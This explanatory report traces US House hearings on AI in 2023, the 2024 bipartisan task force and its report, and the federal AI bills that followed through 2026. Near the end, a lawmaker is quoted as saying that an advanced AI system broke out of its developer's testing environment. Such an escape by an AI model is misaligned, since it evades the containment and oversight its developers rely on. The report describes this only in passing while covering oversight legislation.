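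Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted AI training for the whole population, because people can trust a system too much or too little. He also proposed a system for reporting harms caused by AI and urged Congress to check whether each policy worked and to change it if it did not. He said that if Congress decided to license AI, it might need a new agency. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system. She leaned toward registration, which would let the government keep track of AI developers without deciding who could be one.

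Lofgren also mentioned that some people saw "existential risks to the very nature of our society", but she did not ask the witnesses about them. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican and emergency doctor, later brought up the Terminator films and asked what would keep people safe. Chowdhury answered that such scenarios were "very, very far" away and that Congress should deal with present harms, such as an algorithm that wrongly kept patients of color off kidney transplant lists. Those harms deserved attention, but they were not evidence of how dangerous later systems might become. Matheny had come closer to Lofgren's concern when he asked for research on AI agents that would "persistently follow a set of values in all situations". No member pursued that proposal, and Obernolte questioned what it could mean for AI to have values.

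### 18 October: managing the risks

Obernolte also disliked the word "trustworthy", which he thought gave human qualities to software. He preferred measurable qualities. Matheny replied that engineers call seat belts and brakes trustworthy to mean that they are safe and work reliably in different conditions.

NIST had faced the same problem in writing its AI Risk Management Framework, which grew out of a 2020 law that the Science Committee had developed. The framework breaks trustworthiness into seven qualities, including reliability, safety, security and fairness. It then sets out four kinds of work:

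- **Govern:** decide who in the organization is responsible for AI risks.
- **Map:** work out how people will use a system and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system for those harms.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce first, and whether to use the system at all.

NIST's framework lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable. Because the framework is voluntary, Lieu had suggested in June that the government require federal contractors to follow it. Matheny would have gone further and required cloud companies with federal contracts to impose safety testing on their customers. Either change would have given the government some power over AI companies without creating a new regulator.

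Two House Science subcommittees held a joint hearing on risk management, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), on the afternoon of 18 October. Obernolte chaired it with Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican. Measurement was the hardest part of NIST's risk management framework, for the reason Prabhakar had given Mace's subcommittee a month earlier. The framework has also become political. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

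### 18 October: why privacy came first

That morning, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee had opened the committee's AI series. *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2023) gives the hearing's subtitle as "Building the Foundation for the Use of Artificial Intelligence", while *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (Akin Gump, 2023) has "Setting the Foundation". Members saw a privacy law as that foundation.

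The Energy and Commerce Committee already had a privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which it had approved by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, according to *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation* (Leibowitz, 2023). The bill would have limited the personal data that companies could collect, banned discriminatory uses of that data and required companies to assess the risks of their algorithms. The full House never voted on it. One obstacle was preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker at the time, objected that the bill did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had.

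Members of the two parties wanted such a law for somewhat different reasons. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, called privacy legislation "the bedrock of any AI regulation" and wanted to stop companies from collecting data that harmed consumers. Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, said clear national rules would help American innovators stay ahead of foreign competitors. LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations* that every witness supported the ADPPA's aims. Members had to interrupt the hearing to vote on a new Speaker.

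Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued on practical grounds for starting with privacy. He said a full AI law might be several years away, but privacy was entirely within the committee's jurisdiction and much of the work was done. He did not think existing law was enough. The FTC could probably act against a company that had used an AI copy of Tom Hanks to advertise a dental plan, but a deceptive deepfake with no commercial purpose might be outside its authority. NIST could only issue guidance. He also preferred one federal law to a patchwork of state laws, and 13 states had already passed broad privacy laws. Leibowitz disclosed that he had invested in a privacy technology company and an AI compliance company, both of which might benefit from new rules.

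Amba Kak went further, arguing that "data privacy regulation is AI regulation". She is executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, Kak (2023) put the most emphasis on data minimization, a rule that companies may collect, use and keep only the personal data they reasonably need. The rule applies whether or not a user has clicked "agree", which matters most where people have little choice, such as at work. It also leaves less data for criminals to steal.

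Kak's examples showed what existing privacy laws could do. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT under its privacy law, and OpenAI then let users keep their conversations out of its training data. An Illinois law requiring consent to collect face scans had led to a settlement that stopped Clearview AI from selling its face database to most private companies. The FTC had penalized Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings and using them to improve Alexa. Kak warned that writing AI rules from scratch would mainly help the largest companies, because it would delay regulation and give them more influence over the result.

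Victoria Espinel, who led the software industry group BSA, asked for a privacy law and a separate law on high-risk AI, according to BSA (2023). The second law would require companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems, but they could do it themselves. She said outside audits would not yet work because there were no agreed standards and no body to accredit the auditors. Kak replied that companies would be "grading their own homework", and she wanted them to publish the assessments before releasing a model. Espinel was right about the missing standards, but BSA's members had little reason to hurry to create them. Kak's proposal did not depend on accredited auditors, so Congress could have adopted it sooner.

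The actor Clark Gregg appeared for SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, which was then on strike partly over studios' use of AI to copy actors. He brought Navarro's and Irwin's concerns about consent to a different committee. An actor's face and voice are personal data as well as a source of income, so a privacy law could give performers some protection that copyright does not. The fifth witness, Raffi Krikorian, was chief technology officer of Emerson Collective, an investment and philanthropic organization.

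The argument for passing a privacy law first was sound for harms that begin with the collection of personal data. But such a law would have done little about the weapons risks that Matheny described, or about a model trained on novels and songs. Putting privacy first also made progress on AI depend on a bill that had already failed once.

After its subcommittees held hearings in the autumn, the full Energy and Commerce Committee held one on 13 December about the government's own AI expertise, focusing on the departments of Commerce, Energy, and Health and Human Services. The series followed a sectoral approach, in which each field's existing regulator oversees AI in that field. The proposed privacy law was meant to supply rules common to all fields.

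Congress did not pass that law. Tech Policy Press reported that the ADPPA's successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, had apparently stalled by July 2024, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The committee later set up a working group to try again, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged it to include data minimization and rules for AI. In May 2025 the committee's Republicans reversed the order of 2023 by approving a ten-year ban on state AI rules with no federal framework in place. At a hearing covered by Tech Policy Press, Obernolte defended the ban as a way to bring everyone to the table. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

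## How did the scattered hearings lead to the 2024 task force?

On 20 February 2024, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries announced a bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, to which each appointed 12 members. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the Science Committee's October hearing, became chair. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had questioned witnesses at the Science and Judiciary hearings, became co-chair. According to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), the group would write one report with principles, recommendations and policy proposals "developed in consultation with committees of jurisdiction".

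The task force would not write legislation itself, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, so no committee lost any power over bills. That made it much easier to create than a new committee with authority over AI.

The hearings probably did not lead directly to the task force. Neither leader mentioned the hearings in the announcement. Johnson said Congress needed to understand and plan for a technology that could quickly change the economy and society. Both the hearings and the task force arose because AI fell under many committees and none was in charge of it. After each committee had studied its own part in 2023, the leaders chose members from many committees in 2024 to study AI as a whole.

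### Members and their committees

Johnson said that the members had expertise in AI and represented the relevant committees. The House's committee rosters for 2023 largely support the claim about committees. Eighteen of the 24 members sat on at least one of the six committees that had held AI hearings, and six of those 18 sat on two.

| Committee | AI hearings in 2023 | Members on the task force |
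|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | 8 (Bonamici, Foushee, Franklin, Issa, Lieu, McCormick, Obernolte, Stevens) |
| Energy and Commerce | 5 | 5 (Cammack, Clarke, Dunn, Eshoo, Obernolte) |
| Judiciary | 3 | 4 (Cline, Issa, Lee, Lieu) |
| Oversight | 4 | 3 (Burlison, Cloud, Ocasio-Cortez) |
| Armed Services | 2 | 2 (Jacobs, McCormick) |
| Homeland Security | 1 | 2 (Clarke, Lee) |

These committees are large, with more than 250 seats between them in a House of 435, so 24 names drawn at random would also have included many of their members. Only Science was clearly overrepresented, with roughly a tenth of the House's members but a third of the task force, although it had held just two of the hearings.

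Of the 12 Republicans who chaired or co-chaired an AI hearing in 2023, only Obernolte and Darrell Issa joined the task force. Nancy Mace, who had held more AI hearings than anyone else in the House, did not join. Neither did Frank Lucas, who chaired the full Science Committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the full Energy and Commerce Committee, or their Democratic counterparts, Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone. The leaders did not explain these choices, but the task force had to consult the committees, so the chairs could still influence its report.

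Interest in the subject seems to have mattered more. DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* noted that many task force members, including Obernolte and Lieu, belonged to the AI Caucus, an informal group open to members of any committee. The caucus's co-chair, Anna Eshoo, and vice chair, Don Beyer, were also on the task force. Obernolte also had a master's degree in AI and owned a video game company.

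Three of the remaining six members, French Hill, Bill Foster and Brittany Pettersen, sat on Financial Services, which had held no AI hearing on TRP's list but had started its own study. The Hill reported that the task force came a month after a bipartisan group of lawmakers announced a "working group" on AI. This was almost certainly the Financial Services group, which Patrick McHenry, the committee's chair, and Maxine Waters, its senior Democrat, had announced on 11 January, while House leaders were preparing a group for the whole chamber. French Hill led the 12-member Financial Services group with Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Akin's *House Financial Services Committee Forms AI Working Group* (2024), its duties included overseeing the parts of President Biden's executive order that fell under the committee.

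### Why the leaders acted in early 2024

News reports at the time gave two explanations for the task force. One was that AI legislation had stalled. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2024) reposted an article headlined *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls*. The other was the number of bills. Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* cited a count of 78 AI bills and expected the task force to address many of them. Members had many proposals but no agreed way to decide which ones both parties could support. Lieu had proposed a national AI commission for this purpose in June 2023, but his bill did not pass.

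The House leaders may also have been responding to the Senate. Chuck Schumer had finished his AI forums there in December, and NBC News' *House leaders launch bipartisan artificial intelligence task force* described the House leaders as "getting in on the action". The timing fits this explanation, but neither Johnson nor Jeffries gave it as a reason.

The change of Speaker is a plausible cause, though the evidence is circumstantial. Kevin McCarthy had favored briefings and had not announced a plan for the whole chamber. Mike Johnson created the task force less than four months after replacing him. Fox News reported that Johnson met Sam Altman of OpenAI in January and discussed how the House and Senate could find a bipartisan approach to AI.

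Johnson was interested in AI before he became speaker. On 15 May 2023, he and Lieu, then vice chairman of the House Democratic Caucus, hosted a private dinner for Altman. Lieu said the dinner was meant to "educate members", according to NBC News' *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Johnson spoke of the "extraordinary potential and unprecedented threat that artificial intelligence presents to humanity".

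About 60 House members attended. *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (The New York Times, 2023) reported that Altman demonstrated ChatGPT and took questions for two and a half hours. He had it write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson introducing the bill. One attendee told Fung for *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (2023) that members were "riveted". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that the head of a company facing regulation had been allowed to "present a magic show to the regulators". Goba described the visit as a continuation of the House leadership's briefings for members.

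Nine months after the dinner, Johnson created the task force and Lieu, his co-host, became its co-chair. The dinner shows that the two had already worked together on AI and that Johnson took the subject seriously, but not that Altman proposed the task force or shaped its instructions. Neither host mentioned the dinner in the announcement. Lieu was an obvious choice even without it, since he knew the subject and belonged to the Democratic leadership. By February, Johnson was emphasizing keeping America ahead more than any threat to humanity.

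The link to Biden's executive order is the weakest. GZERO Media noted that the task force came only months after the order. Republicans who thought the president had gone too far had a reason to want Congress to set its own policy, but neither leader gave this as a reason in February.

### Closed meetings and the choice about licensing

The task force first met privately in Johnson's office. In Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, Obernolte explained he wanted members to feel free to ask questions that might "expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". Schumer had given a similar reason for closing his forums. Obernolte also expected to hold a hearing or two on each main subject, some with formal witnesses. He and Lieu later described the task force's work as discussions and roundtables with more than 100 experts, according to the Office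 of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026).

Participants in private meetings also had no audience to perform for, but the meetings left less of a public record than the 2023 hearings, whose transcripts show who asked for what and which members pushed back.

At the first meeting, members discussed deepfakes in elections, unfair bias and intellectual property. They also discussed their largest choice, which Obernolte described as between a "broad-based licensing scheme as Europe has done" and more power for existing regulators. Under licensing, a company would need the government's permission to develop or release certain AI systems. The second option was the sectoral approach that Energy and Commerce had followed in its hearings.

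Obernolte's comparison with Europe was imprecise. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and places duties on the makers of high-risk systems, many of whom can check their own compliance, but it does not generally require developers to get a license. Altman had asked for licensing in 2023, along with a new agency to run it.

Licensing can stop a dangerous model in any field before anyone uses it. But it requires an agency that can tell which models are dangerous, and it can protect large companies from smaller rivals, as Daniel Ho had warned Mace's subcommittee. The sectoral approach relies on existing regulators, who know their own fields and already have legal powers, but none of them is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help write both loan decisions and computer viruses. This approach also had a political advantage in the House, because it let every committee keep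 oversight of its own regulators and jurisdiction over part of AI policy.

### What the report recommended

The task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024 and then stopped work. The report contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, according to a passage quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) also gives 66 findings but counts 85 recommendations.

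The task force chose the sectoral approach. One of its seven guiding principles was to keep relying on existing regulators, and it recommended giving them the money and expertise to deal with AI.

About half of the chapters dealt with the main subject of a 2023 hearing, including government use, privacy, copyright, deepfakes, energy and health care. That overlap is weak evidence of influence, since any broad study of AI would have covered most of them. Other chapters, such as those on agriculture and small business, had no matching hearing. The recommendations are stronger evidence, because the task force was most specific where the parties had already agreed in 2023 and put off most of the disputes that the hearings had left open.

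- **Government use:** The task force wanted OMB to set policy and NIST to give agencies technical help. It also wanted agencies to disclose how they used AI, recruit more experts and defend their networks with it. Mace and Andrew Garbarino had raised most of these points.
- **Copyright:** It made no recommendation for a law on training models with protected works, because courts were still hearing the main cases. It did favor giving people rights over their own identity to combat deepfakes. Impersonation had been the subject on which the two sides came closest in Issa's hearing.
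- **Privacy:** It asked Congress for privacy laws that applied to all technologies and for ways to share data while protecting privacy. This was much vaguer than the ADPPA, the privacy bill of 2022.
- **Open models:** It did not endorse restrictions on models that anyone can download, but it left room for them later. Jason Matheny's objection, that a company cannot take back an open release, remained unanswered.
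- **State laws:** It described several forms of preemption. Congress could set a national minimum, set a maximum, or stop states from acting for a time. The task force recommended a study before Congress chose.

None of the 15 chapters was about catastrophic accidents or the loss of human control over advanced AI. The task force supported research on evaluating AI and on technical standards, but this fell well short of the pre-release testing Matheny had wanted for the largest models.

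Lieu was frank about the report's limits. When the Office of Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced its completion in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, Lieu said, "We don't know what we don't know," and called the report "only the first step". Its caution probably helped 24 members as far apart politically as Eric Burlison and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to sign it, but it also left most of the difficult decisions to the committees.

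### From recommendations to bills

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, is the clearest case of a recommendation becoming law. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The task force deserves only part of the credit, because senators had introduced the bill six months before the task force released its report.

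In April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act to carry out many of the other recommendations, which were still pending. It combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals on subjects such as testing standards, research computing, AI training, deepfake victims and whistleblowers. Members had previously introduced many of these proposals as separate bills. Foster's bill to require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications had not moved past introduction by February, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

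Republicans acted faster on preemption, but without the study. Energy and Commerce Republicans approved their ten-year ban on state AI rules five months after the report. The task force had described such a ban as an option but had not recommended it. In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state systems, and he issued an executive order on the subject the next month. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise. The Senate's near-unanimous vote to remove the ten-year ban supports this argument.

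Obernolte then looked for that compromise with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had not been on the task force. On 4 June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which was 269 pages long according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years instead of ten, and placed new duties on the companies building the most powerful models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists transparency rules and audits among the draft's main provisions.

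The draft satisfied few organized interests. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, but still called it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

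Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the plan as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage the risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. It would set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risks. The cosponsors included Scott Franklin, another former task force member, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who had served in the Financial Services working group. Houchin said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

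The bill would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, whatever people use those models for. Existing regulators, which each cover a separate field, are badly placed to do this. The bill does not create a licensing system, but it is closer to what Matheny requested in 2023 than to anything the task force recommended in 2024.

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state rules to survive the November elections but thought the elections could make a federal standard more likely.

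### Committees after the task force

The House has kept dividing AI among its committees. In 2025, one analyst from the R Street Institute testified before three of them in about two months: the Science Committee on competition with China, Energy and Commerce on state and foreign regulation, and Oversight on the government's own use of AI. Competition with China and government use had both come up in the 2023 hearings.

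The online tracker *Hearings*, although incomplete, lists AI hearings by at least six House committees between June 2025 and April 2026. Three of them held hearings on 14 January 2026. Science examined Trump's AI Action Plan, Foreign Affairs discussed the "AI arms race" with China, and Education and the Workforce opened a series on preparing Americans for AI. That series had reached six hearings by mid-April and was a planned program within one committee, like Energy and Commerce's in the autumn of 2023.

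Two subcommittees now have artificial intelligence in their names. One belongs to Financial Services and also handles digital assets and financial technology. The other is the Judiciary subcommittee that Issa led in 2023.
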